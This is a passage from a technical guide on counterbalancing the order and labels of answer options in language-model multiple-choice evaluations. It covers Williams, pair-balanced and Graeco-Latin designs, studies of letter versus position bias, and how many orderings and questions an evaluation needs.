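| 1 | A B D C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B C A D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C D B A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D A C B | DA, AC, CB |

Four contents form 12 ordered pairs, and the last column contains each of them once. In the example above, B would lose 0.025 on average, the same as under full permutation, but with only four orderings, as in a rotation set. Each content also comes somewhere before each other content in two of the four orderings, because ordering 3 reverses ordering 1 and ordering 4 reverses ordering 2.

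For any even K, the first ordering in the square begins with the first content in the list, then takes the rest alternately from the front and back of what remains. For six options this gives A B F C E D. Each later ordering replaces every letter in the previous one with the next letter of the alphabet, and F with A. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* does this automatically.

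With an odd number of options, this method needs 2K orderings. If the contents are arranged in a circle, each content in an ordering is some number of steps forward from the one before it. In A B D C, the steps are 1, 2 and 3. Replacing every letter with the next one leaves the steps unchanged, so K orderings can balance all neighbours only if the first ordering uses each step from 1 to K − 1 exactly once. Those steps add up to K(K − 1)/2. If K is odd, this is a multiple of K, so the ordering would end on the content it began with, which is impossible because an ordering lists each content only once. If K is even, the ordering ends half a turn from where it began, so this problem does not arise.

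The usual remedy is to add the reverse of every ordering. For five options, the evaluator uses A B E C D, its four shifts and the reverses of all five, so every ordered pair is adjacent exactly twice. For three options, this gives all six possible orderings. The proof covers only squares made by shifting, and balanced squares of K orderings that are not made this way exist for some odd K, such as nine.

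The study of models that give scores from 1 to 5, described earlier, also used ten orderings, the rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and of its reverse. In these orderings, scores 1 and 2 are neighbours eight times, while 1 and 3 never are. The doubled Williams square would have made every pair of scores neighbours equally often with the same number of calls.

### From drug trials to prompts

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, developed these squares for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same subject. In a crossover trial, for example, each patient receives every treatment in turn, and one drug may still be acting when the next begins (a carry-over effect). If drug A always came just before drug B, researchers would attribute some of A's effect to B. James V. Bradley published a proof of the construction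 in 1958, in *Complete Counterbalancing of Immediate Sequential Effects in a Latin Square Design*, and the Waterloo generator uses his method.

*Optimal Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2020) describes a real trial in which eighty patients each received four treatments in one of the sequences ABCD, BDAC, CADB or DCBA. These sequences form another Williams square.

Separate model calls have no carry-over if each starts a fresh context, because the model sees only the current prompt. The evaluator can therefore send the orderings in any sequence. In a multiple-choice evaluation, a Williams square balances which options are neighbours within a prompt. It serves its original purpose of balancing carry-over when several questions share a context, as in a test that asks four questions in one conversation. Each question and answer then stays in the context for the next, so the questions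 correspond to the treatments and each conversation corresponds to a patient.

In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases, each time choosing from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks. No framework was the correct one, so there was no answer key to balance. They used a Williams square of order ten to arrange the list, so that across the ten orderings each framework appeared once in each position and once directly before each of the other nine. They ran each ordering three times per case, giving 450 runs per model, each in its own context.

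An even simpler recipe works when K + 1 is prime, as with four, six, ten or twelve options. If the contents are numbered from 1 to K, position j in ordering i gets the content whose number is the remainder when i × j is divided by K + 1. With ten options, ordering 3 is 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. With four options, the recipe produces exactly the sequences of the eighty-patient trial. The result is a Williams square in which no ordered pair appears twice at any one distance. *Roman and Vatican Crossover Designs* (2019) calls this a Vatican square. It is useful if options influence each other from two or three places away.

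For an even number of options, there is little reason to prefer rotations, because a Williams square uses the same number of orderings and also balances neighbours. The practical gain may be small, because the choice of Latin-square set made little difference in the comparisons described earlier. However, none of the twelve sets that Ok and colleagues compared was a Williams square, because those sets exclude reversals, which every four-option Williams square contains.

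### Pair-balanced sets

In a Williams square, the position of one option still depends on the positions of the others. In the square above, B is always second when A is first. If A is the correct option and B the strongest distractor, the two could occupy 12 combinations of positions, but the square covers only four. Many errors involve a choice between two such options, so an evaluator may want to cover all 12.

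A *pair-balanced* set does this for every two contents. Each ordering puts one ordered pair of contents in the first two positions, and there are K(K − 1) such pairs, so the size of the set must be a multiple of K(K − 1). With four options, the smallest possible size is 12, and the *even permutations* reach it. These are the orderings that someone can make from ABCD with an even number of swaps of two options:

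| First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D | A C D B | A D B C |
| B A D C | B D C A | B C A D |
| C D A B | C A B D | C B D A |
| D C B A | D B A C | D A C B |

Once any two contents are placed in any two positions, the other two can fill the remaining positions in two ways. These differ by a single swap, so exactly one of the two orderings is even. Each placement of two contents therefore appears exactly once in the table. Each column of the table is also a Latin-square set, so an evaluator can start with four calls per question and add the other eight later without losing position balance.

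For five options, we can number the contents and positions from 0 to 4 and put content (ax + b) mod 5 in position x, where a is an integer from 1 to 4 and b is an integer from 0 to 4. With a = 2 and b = 1, the ordering is 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, or B D A C E. The four values of a and five values of b give 20 orderings.

This set is pair-balanced because the contents of any two positions determine a and b. If content y is in position x and content y′ is in position x′, then a(x − x′) equals y − y′ modulo 5. Because 5 is prime, exactly one a satisfies this, and b follows from it. The orderings with a = 1 are the rotations of A B C D E, and those with a = 4 are the rotations of its reverse. An evaluator who already has results for those ten orderings needs only ten more. The same formula works for any prime K, and a version with different arithmetic works for K = 4, 8 and 9.

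Averaging over a pair-balanced set of orderings gives the same result as averaging over all K! orderings for any effect that depends only on the positions of two option contents. Effects that involve three contents at once can remain, such as a correct option being chosen less often when it sits between two similar distractors.

The table compares the smallest sets of each kind:

| Options (K) | Position-balanced | Neighbours balanced as well | Pair-balanced | Full permutation |
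|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 720 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | at least 180 | 3,628,800 |

### Why ten options have no set of 90

Ten options should need 10 × 9 = 90 orderings by the counting rule, but a result from geometry shows that no pair-balanced set of that size exists.

On a grid with ten rows for the positions and ten columns for the contents, an ordering marks ten cells, one in each row and one in each column. In a pair-balanced set of 90 orderings, any two cells in different rows and columns would belong to exactly one ordering. If each ordering, row and column is called a "line", any two of the 100 cells would lie on exactly one of the 110 lines.

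Mathematicians call such a system an affine plane of order ten, and adding one more line turns it into a projective plane of order ten. Barth (2016), in *The non-existence of sharply 2-transitive sets of permutations in Sp(2d,2)*, notes the general correspondence between sets of permutations like this one and projective planes. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and S. Swiercz used an exhaustive computer search to show that no projective plane of order ten exists, so the 90 orderings cannot exist. For the same reason, no set of 30 orderings works for six options, but a set of 60 does.

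The next possible size for a set of orderings of ten options is 180. Group theory gives a set of 360 orderings, which requires too many calls per question for most benchmarks. On a test such as MMLU-Pro, a Williams square is more realistic, with ten calls per question.

### Order-of-addition experiments

Statisticians have studied these sets for order-of-addition experiments, in which the outcome depends on the order in which components are combined, such as chemicals in a reaction or drugs in a therapy. In *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, Voelkel (2017) gives an early example, Ronald Fisher's experiment testing a lady's claim that she could tell whether the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first.

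There are two main models of the outcome, which Huang and Xu, in *Models for Order-of-Addition Screening Experiments*, set side by side. The pairwise-order model has one effect for each pair of components, depending on which comes first:

outcome = β₀ + Σ β_ij · z_ij

Here z_ij is +1 if component i comes before component j and −1 if it comes after. The component-position model instead has a separate effect for each component in each position. For a multiple-choice question, the components are the option contents and the outcome could be the log-odds of the correct answer in one ordering.

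Yang, Sun and Xu (2020), in *A Component-Position Model, Analysis and Design for Order-of-Addition Experiments*, introduced *component orthogonal arrays*, which are the same thing as pair-balanced sets. Under the component-position model, these arrays are as efficient per run as the full set of orderings. Voelkel had designed other arrays for the pairwise-order model, whose size must be a multiple of 12 when there are more than three components. Stokes and Xu (2022), in *A Position-Based Approach for Design and Analysis of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, compared the two kinds. For four components and 12 orderings, they found these efficiencies, where 1 means as precise per run as all 24 orderings and 0 means that the set cannot estimate all the effects:

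| Set of 12 orderings | Pairwise-order effects | Component-position effects |
|---|---|---|
| Even permutations | 0.909 | 1 |
| Voelkel's first array | 1 | 0.758 |
| Voelkel's second array | 1 | 0 |

Voelkel's second array balances how often each component comes before each other component, but not how often each appears in each position. One component is never in second place, while another is there six times. Position bias is better documented than pairwise order effects in multiple-choice evaluations, so the even permutations are the safer set, and they lose little if pairwise order turns out to matter more.

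Stokes and Xu also tested how well results from 12 orderings predict results from the other 12. In an experiment with four cancer drugs, they fitted five models to the 12 sequences in a component orthogonal array, then predicted the outcomes for all 24 sequences. The predictions correlated with the measured outcomes at 0.87 to 0.90. These results are encouraging, but half of the 24 sequences had been used for fitting, and findings from tumour cells may not apply to language models.

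An evaluator may want to add a benchmark's original ordering to a chosen set that lacks it. Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou (2026) proved in *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments* that adding any single ordering to an array of Voelkel's kind gives a set that estimates the pairwise-order effects at least as precisely overall as any other set of the same size. This applies when the analyst fits the model by regression. In a plain average, the extra ordering would upset the balance, so its result should be reported separately.

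### Auditing a set by counting

An evaluator can check a published set of n orderings of K options in a few minutes by counting. Each content should appear in each position n/K times, come before each other content n/2 times and, for neighbour balance, come immediately before each other content n/K times. The counts should include the wrong options as well as the correct one, particularly when conclusions depend on which wrong option a model chose.

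*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipSet, a benchmark that tests whether models that read images can work out what someone else sees. A picture shows a card with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey on the opposite side, and the model has to say what the monkey sees. The four options are the correct answer ("18"), the *egocentric* answer, which repeats the camera's view ("81"), a *confusable* answer that looks similar to the correct one ("78") and a *random* answer ("87"). Each of the 28 items appears in 12 layouts, which makes 336 calls per model.

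Wang and colleagues state that each answer type appears equally often in each position. The layouts printed in their appendix give these counts:

| Answer type | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Egocentric | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Confusable | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The correct and confusable answers are balanced, but the egocentric and random ones are not. The 12 layouts are exactly those of the 24 possible orderings in which the egocentric answer comes before the random one.

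This matters because the egocentric answer is the subject of the study. A model that ignored the picture and always chose A would give the egocentric answer 50% of the time, the correct and confusable answers 25% each, and the random answer never. Two of the 103 models, one listed under Falcon and the other under OmniLMM, gave 25.0% correct and 50.0% egocentric answers. The most likely explanation is that both always chose A. If so, their egocentric rate measures only a preference for the first option.

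The main finding still holds, because egocentric answers made up 75.9% of all answers across the 103 models, and a preference for positions alone could not push that figure above 50% in these layouts. The exact rate and the comparison between egocentric and random errors are less certain, because a preference for early options increases egocentric errors and reduces random ones.

Wang and colleagues checked for position effects and judged them minimal. Across the 12 layouts, the egocentric rate varied by about 9 percentage points, which is modest next to its average of 75.9%. But accuracy varied by up to about 11 points and the confusable rate by about 12, more than their averages of 9.0% and 8.3%. The confusable rate was especially high in layouts 7 to 9, the only three with the confusable answer at A, which is what a preference for the first option would produce.

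The repair requires no extra calls. Swapping the egocentric and random answers in six of the layouts turns the set into the 12 even permutations:

| Layout | As published | Pair-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 78, 81, 87 | unchanged |
| 2 | 18, 81, 78, 87 | 18, 87, 78, 81 |
| 3 | 18, 81, 87, 78 | unchanged |
| 4 | 81, 18, 78, 87 | unchanged |
| 5 | 81, 18, 87, 78 | 87, 18, 81, 78 |
| 6 | 81, 87, 18, 78 | unchanged |
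| 7 | 78, 18, 81, 87 | 78, 18, 87, 81 |
| 8 | 78, 81, 18, 87 | unchanged |
| 9 | 78, 81, 87, 18 | 78, 87, 81, 18 |
| 10 | 81, 78, 18, 87 | 87, 78, 18, 81 |
| 11 | 81, 78, 87, 18 | unchanged |
| 12 | 81, 87, 78, 18 | 87, 81, 78, 18 |

Every answer type now appears three times in each position and comes before each of the others in six layouts. A model that always chose A would select each answer type 25% of the time, so its position bias would not look like an egocentric bias.

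## Labels, fixed options and example questions: what reordering leaves unbalanced

The designs described so far move the answer contents under fixed labels, so they cancel the model's combined preference for a letter and its position but cannot separate the two.

In *PageRecall* (2026), a project on answering questions from scientific literature, the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions and A for only 8, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. The system may have favoured the letter D or whichever option came last.

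More data of the same kind would not separate the letter's effect from the position's. Suppose the letter A doubles an option's odds and the first position multiplies them by 1.5. The first option's odds then triple in every ordering. They would also triple if the letter tripled them and the position had no effect, or if the letter multiplied them by six and the position halved them.

### When the cause matters

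A fair score does not require separating label bias from position bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions and found that some models avoided D. The paper acknowledges that this cannot separate the two biases, but the average over the four placements is still balanced. Zheng and colleagues also treat the two as a single bias in their correction method, PriDe.

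The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. New labels can reduce a preference for the letter D but not a preference for the last option. Knowing the cause also helps predict how a model will behave with another format, such as a numbered or bulleted list. A small combined bias can also hide two larger ones that oppose each other. Zheng and colleagues suspected such opposing biases in two Llama 2 models, where removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC.

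Asking the model to ignore the order does not reliably correct either bias. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, its bias on MMLU rose slightly.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the causes with two experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters down the list, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. They measured bias by the spread of recalls. The recall of a letter is the accuracy on questions whose correct option has that letter, and the spread is the standard deviation across letters. The results for gpt-3.5-turbo were:

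| Labels | Spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Spread, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| The same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling lets each letter appear in any position, so position bias should average out of the recalls. The spread in recall hardly changed with shuffling, which suggests that the letters caused most of it. The spread almost disappeared when there were no letters, which also supports this explanation.

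The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the letters also meant the model had to write out the whole option, and that change alone might have reduced the bias. The shuffling experiment avoids this problem, but its odd-looking prompt probably caused the loss of three to four points of accuracy.

Among the other models, llama-30B and Falcon-40B were much less biased without letters, but their bias was still pronounced. Zheng and colleagues conclude that position bias exists but is irregular and varies with the model and the task.

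Removing the letters can also make results worse. When Lin and colleagues tried it with three audio models on two benchmarks, accuracy fell by 5 to 17 points in all six cases, and their measure of bias rose in four.

### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested the labels and the way of answering separately. They made 1,000 nonsense questions from random words, each with four random options, one of which they arbitrarily marked correct. A model can only guess, so it should score about 25%.

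Researchers tested 13 open models with five example questions in the prompt. In each run, they put the correct option under the same letter in all the test questions and examples. With ordinary letters, every model averaged at least 40%, and some exceeded 95%. The models had picked up on the position or letter of the correct answers in the examples. The written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to those answers.

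Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes, had the models write out the chosen option in full, or did both. A small language model matched each written answer to the closest option. Each change lowered scores on the nonsense questions, and writing out the option lowered them more. With both changes, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%. These results support the doubt about Zheng and colleagues' second experiment, since part of the apparent label bias may come from answering with a letter.

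On five real benchmarks, using dashes and full answers cut the variance of accuracy across placements to about a third on average. The size of that drop partly reflects a harsh test, because on four of the benchmarks all the correct answers in the examples were again in the same position as those in the test questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Nowak and colleagues did not move the correct answers in the examples, and the variance fell by about half on average but rose for four of the 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, the average improvement was close to zero.

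The method added about 3% to the running time in the reported test and does not need the model's probabilities. But replacing labels with dashes does not remove position bias, so the evaluator still has to reorder the options. Matching answers to options by similarity also seems risky when the options differ by a single digit or a "not", and an exact match is safer in those cases.

### Evidence that order matters more

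Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. They gave six models each question twice and counted how often the answer changed. In one comparison, they reversed the labels but left the contents in place. In another, they reversed the whole list, so that each content kept its letter. In the third, they reversed the contents under fixed letters, as an ordinary reordering does. These are the percentages of changed answers on MMLU for four of the models:

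| Model | Labels reversed | List reversed, letters attached | Contents reversed, letters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 42.6 |

Across six benchmarks, the three commercial models were more sensitive to the order of the list than to the labels in 17 of 18 cases. The Llama 2 models had no consistent pattern.

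The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because they measure different things. A flip rate counts every changed answer, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the spread of recalls. Reversing the list also changes which options come before which others, so Wei and colleagues' figures for order include arrangement effects.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied labels and order independently. They gave a model three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. The sets were random, so an unbiased model would choose each position and each label half the time. They combined two orders of the sets, two orders of the labels, two kinds of label (letters or symbols), two wordings of the question ("closer" or "farther"), and answers with or without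 an explanation. This made 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets.

| Model | Chose the first option | Chose B over C | Chose % over * |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.2% | 64.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

All three models had both biases, and label bias was larger than order bias when the options had letters. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed GPT-4's label bias but made its order bias much worse. GPT-4 chose the first option 53.6% of the time with letters and 73.4% with symbols. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when the labels are weaker cues. Reducing one bias can therefore increase the other, so an evaluator who changes the labels should measure order bias again.

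Neither cause generally dominates. Letters seem to explain most of the lopsidedness in gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy, while order explains more of the changed answers in several commercial models. All these models are old, and newer experiments rarely separate the two causes. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept the letters in alphabetical order when they tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, and conclude that reordering is the only viable remedy for commercial models that return only text. For label bias, an alternative is to mark the options with dashes and have the model write out its full answer, but reordering works whichever cause is larger.

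### A Graeco-Latin design with four prompts

An evaluator who needs to know the cause can move the labels and the contents separately. For four options, this takes four prompts, the same number as a rotation set. The numbers below are contents, and the letters are the labels printed in front of them:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1 | B: 2 | C: 3 | D: 4 |
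| 2 | C: 2 | D: 1 | A: 4 | B: 3 |
| 3 | D: 3 | C: 4 | B: 1 | A: 2 |
| 4 | B: 4 | A: 3 | D: 2 | C: 1 |

This is a *Graeco-Latin square*, which combines two Latin squares so that every pair of symbols appears exactly once. It has three balances, which are easy to check:

- **Content and position:** content 1 is first, second, third and fourth in the four prompts, and every other content also appears once in each position.
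- **Label and position:** A is first, third, fourth and second, and every other label also appears once in each position.
- **Content and label:** content 1 has the labels A, D, B and C, and every other content also has each label once.

In the radiator question, contents 1 to 4 are "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical". Phi-3-mini will answer A, A, A, A if it is biased toward the letter A, and A, C, D, B if it is biased toward the first position. In the rotation set, either bias would produce A every time.

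If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also measure the label and position biases. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities works here too if labels multiply an option's odds by a fixed factor, as positions did in the earlier calculation. The four options labelled A include every content, position and prompt once, and so do the four labelled B. Subtracting the average logarithm for B from the average for A leaves only the difference between the two label effects. The same subtraction works for positions. If only the chosen answers are available, the evaluator can count how often the model chooses each label and each position over many questions.

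When the number of options, K, is odd, a formula gives the design. If prompts, positions, contents and labels are all numbered from 0 to K − 1, position r of prompt j gets content j + r and label j + 2r, both modulo K. Five options therefore take five prompts.

No Graeco-Latin square exists for two or six options. With two options, the second prompt has to reverse both the contents and the labels, so each content keeps its original label. Brucks and Toubia solved this by using all four combinations of content order and label order. For six options, Leonhard Euler suspected in the 18th century that no square existed, and Gaston Tarry confirmed it in 1900. Crossing six content orders with six label orders works instead, but takes 36 prompts. Mathematicians showed in 1959 that a square does exist for ten options, which Euler had not expected.

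### What the four prompts assume

The calculation assumes that content, position and label do not interact. Zhu (2005), in *Statistics 514*, a Purdue University course, describes the ordinary Latin-square model as "completely additive", and a Graeco-Latin square extends the same assumption to one more factor. This assumption calls for caution because GPT-4's order bias is stronger with symbols, which means that labels can change the effect of position.

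An interaction between label and position can make the score unfair. Suppose the label A adds 0.8 to an option's log-odds, but only when that option is also first. In the four prompts of the Graeco-Latin design, only content 1 is ever both first and labelled A, so only its average rises, by 0.2. In a rotation set with fixed letters, every content is first and labelled A once, so they all gain the same 0.2. So although the Graeco-Latin design is better for finding the cause of a bias, it is less safe for scoring.

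One solution is to cross the four content orders with the four label orders, which takes 16 prompts and gives each content every combination of label and position once. Another, which needs fewer prompts, is to number the contents at random for each question, so that the advantage falls on the correct option in about a quarter of the questions. NIST's *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs*, a page on squares that balance further factors, advises randomising as much as the design allows.

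The other drawback of the Graeco-Latin design is that three of its four prompts list the letters out of order. This may lower accuracy, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the score is not comparable with one from an ordinary test. It makes sense to run the design on a few hundred questions to find the cause of a bias, and to take the score from a balanced set with the letters in order.

### "None of the above" and "both A and B"

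Some options lose their meaning when they move. "None of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list. The evaluator can leave it there and rotate the other three options through the first three positions, which takes three calls. This balances those three with one another, but "none of the above" always gets the bias for the label D and the last position.

In the answer-moving experiment, llama-30B scored 16 points lower with every correct answer at D than it did on average with them at A, B or C. If the same bias applied to questions with "none of the above", the model would seem 16 points worse at identifying questions with no right answer than at picking right answers, even if it was equally good at both.

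Rewording solves this problem, because "None of the other options is correct" and "All of the other options are correct" can go in any position. The evaluator should use the new wording in every ordering, including the original one, so that only the order changes. If the wording has to stay, the evaluator can at least score these questions separately and check the key for imbalance. If "none of the above" is correct on 10% of four-option questions and the other positions have 30% each, the shortfall t is 0.15, nearly as large as for MMAU's very uneven key.

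Options that refer to other options by letter are a more serious problem, because reordering can make the answer key wrong. Suppose a question asks for the solutions of x² = 4, with the options "2", "−2", "both A and B" and "0". The correct answer is C. Rotating the options by one place gives "0", "2", "−2", "both A and B". The last option now means 0 and 2, so no option is correct, but a scoring program would still mark the last one as correct.

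Replacing the letters with the contents ("both 2 and −2") prevents this. Before reordering a benchmark's options, an evaluator should search it for phrases such as "both A", "A and C", "neither", "of the above" and "all of these".

### Numbers in order

Answer options that are numbers or dates keep their meaning when reordered, but reordering them disrupts the logical order that Gupta and colleagues found in most MMLU questions.

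The least disruptive solution is to use only ascending and descending order. With one call per question, the evaluator can choose the direction so that the correct answer is at A as often as at D, and at B as often as at C. Reversal does not balance the outer positions against the inner ones. Someone writing a new test can avoid the problem by choosing wrong answers so that the correct number is the smallest, second-smallest, third-smallest and largest equally often.

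Rotation balances positions and disturbs a sorted list very little. For example, the list 10, 20, 30, 40 becomes 40, 10, 20, 30, in which the numbers drop only once. In two of the orderings in the Williams square for four options, such as 30, 40, 20, 10, the numbers drop twice. This is a reason to prefer rotations for sorted options, even though a Williams square balances neighbours better.

The evaluator can also measure whether disturbing the order matters. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions in the original list, they are spread evenly in every rotation. A general preference for certain positions then can't explain why average accuracy is lower in the three disturbed rotations than in the sorted one. The drop suggests that the order itself helped, or that the model had seen the original question in training.

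### Rating scales

On a rating scale, the order of the options is part of the instrument, and the labels have meaning. If "4" means "good", a model that often answers 4 may rate generously or be biased toward the digit. Reordering the scores balances their positions but does not separate these explanations, because 4 still means "good" wherever it appears. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) therefore treats the type of label and the order of the choices as separate factors. It uses five types of label: lower-case and capital letters, lower-case and capital Roman numerals, and ordinary digits.

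*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured position bias in six open models that grade texts on a five-point scale. Across the ten balanced orderings, an unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries of news articles, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score listed 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

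The study then tested whether balancing brings the grades closer to human ratings. For each text, it averaged ten grades from either balanced orderings, random orderings or the usual order repeated. Balanced orderings correlated better with human ratings than the usual order in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly for the strongly biased models. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose by 0.083 on the news summaries. The gain for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B was 0.018, and on a set of stories it was too small to distinguish from chance.

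Some of the gain may come from averaging varied grades rather than from removing bias. The default temperature was zero, so ten repeats of the same prompt probably gave nearly the same grade, while ten different orderings gave grades that varied. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, with no clear difference in ten of the twelve combinations. This is only weak evidence that balancing is unnecessary, because ten random orderings also partly balance the positions.

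Balancing can matter even when the correlation barely changes. In the same study, reordering the scale changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. When one prompt covered several grading criteria, such as coherence and fluency, their order also affected the grades. An evaluator can rotate the criteria in the same way as the options, or ask about each in a separate call.

### Balancing the example questions

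Example questions in the prompt have their own answer key, and rotating the test question's options does not balance it. Wei and colleagues summarise earlier findings that models favour the label most frequent among the examples and the one nearest the end of the prompt. The nonsense questions show how strong the examples' influence can be. The placement ranges of several newer models also grew when Li and colleagues added examples.

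With four options, four examples can have one correct answer at each letter. Five examples cannot be even, so if an established test requires five, the letter that appears twice should vary from question to question. The last letter should vary as well. The rows of a Williams square provide suitable keys:

| Key | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
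| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The evaluator reorders the options in each example to produce these keys. Each letter then comes last in one key, and the correct answer to each example appears under each letter once. The simpler key A, B, C, D also uses each letter once, but a model could continue the pattern.

Each key should go to a quarter of the test questions, chosen without regard to their correct answers. All the orderings of one question should use the same key. Otherwise, a changed answer could be due to the examples rather than the order of the options.

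The example questions should stay the same when the evaluator moves the correct answers of the test questions. If the correct answers in both move together, as in most of Nowak and colleagues' runs, the result combines position bias with copying from the examples. Such runs are useful for testing whether a model copies, but they overstate the position bias it would have with balanced examples.

### Recording choices by content

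When the options are reordered, the letter alone no longer identifies a model's answer. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orderings of the radiator question, choosing a different option each time. A model that always chose "heat" would have answered A, B, C and D.

The scoring program has to convert each letter back to the option it stood for before it compares or combines answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this with two-option questions. It swaps which option is called A and which B, then converts all the probabilities back to the original options before pooling them.

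The safest way to identify an option's content is by a fixed number, such as its place in the original benchmark, because two options may have almost the same text. For every call, the evaluator should save the question, the order of the contents, the order of the labels, the answer key of the examples and the model's raw output. From these, the evaluator can work out the label, position and content of each answer, and can correct a mistake in the conversion without running the model again.

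## How many orderings and how many questions: the cost in samples

With 2,000 calls, an evaluator can ask 2,000 questions once each, or 500 questions in four orderings each. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to estimate a model's ability, to score it on a particular benchmark or to measure position bias.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator draws n questions at random from a large pool and asks each in m random orderings, chosen separately for every question. Let p_i be the probability that the model answers question i correctly in a random ordering. Phi-3-mini got the radiator question right in one of its four rotations, so its p_i for that question is probably near 0.25.

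For a given question, one answer is right with probability p_i and so has variance p_i(1 − p_i). The average of m answers has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. Let W be the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over the pool, which is the variance within a question across orderings. Questions also differ in difficulty, so let B be the variance of p_i between questions. A question's average score then has variance B + W/m, and averaging over n independent questions divides this by n:

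variance of mean accuracy = B/n + W/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance the same way for models that answer with some randomness. Here W covers both that randomness and the effect of reordering.

B and W always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's accuracy over the pool. At 70% accuracy the sum is 0.21, which might divide into B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. These values give the following standard errors:

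| Questions | Orderings of each | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.05 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.82 |
| 500 | unlimited | – | 1.73 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.02 |

Quadrupling the number of orderings reduces the standard error by 11%, while quadrupling the number of questions halves it. Extra orderings reduce only the W term, so they can lower the variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/B, which is 1.4 here.

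Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this factor for 16 models that each solved 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The median was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. These figures come from rerunning identical prompts at a low temperature, so the factor may well differ for reordered multiple-choice questions.

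### What balancing changes

A rotation set removes the part of W that comes from the position of the correct option, whereas four random orderings only reduce it. If W had no other source, the W term would be zero and the standard error for 500 questions would fall from 1.82 to 1.73 points. Some of W normally remains, because answers also depend on the order of the other options and on randomness.

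Balanced orderings can therefore improve this kind of estimate only slightly over random ones. *Rotation Is Not Enough* reports designs that reduce ordering variance more than rotation does with the same number of calls, but the same limit applies to them. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) compared random and rotated orderings on questions about images. On samples of 300 questions, combining five random orderings gave an accuracy within 0.8 points of the accuracy from the rotation set.

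With one call per question, a balanced key also barely reduces the standard error. Suppose a model scores 76%, 72%, 68% and 64% with the correct option in each of the four positions. The variance between these accuracies is 0.002, out of a total variance of 0.21. Balancing the key lowers the standard error for 500 questions from 2.05 to 2.04 points. It is still worth doing because it removes an avoidable error without extra calls.

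### More questions to estimate ability

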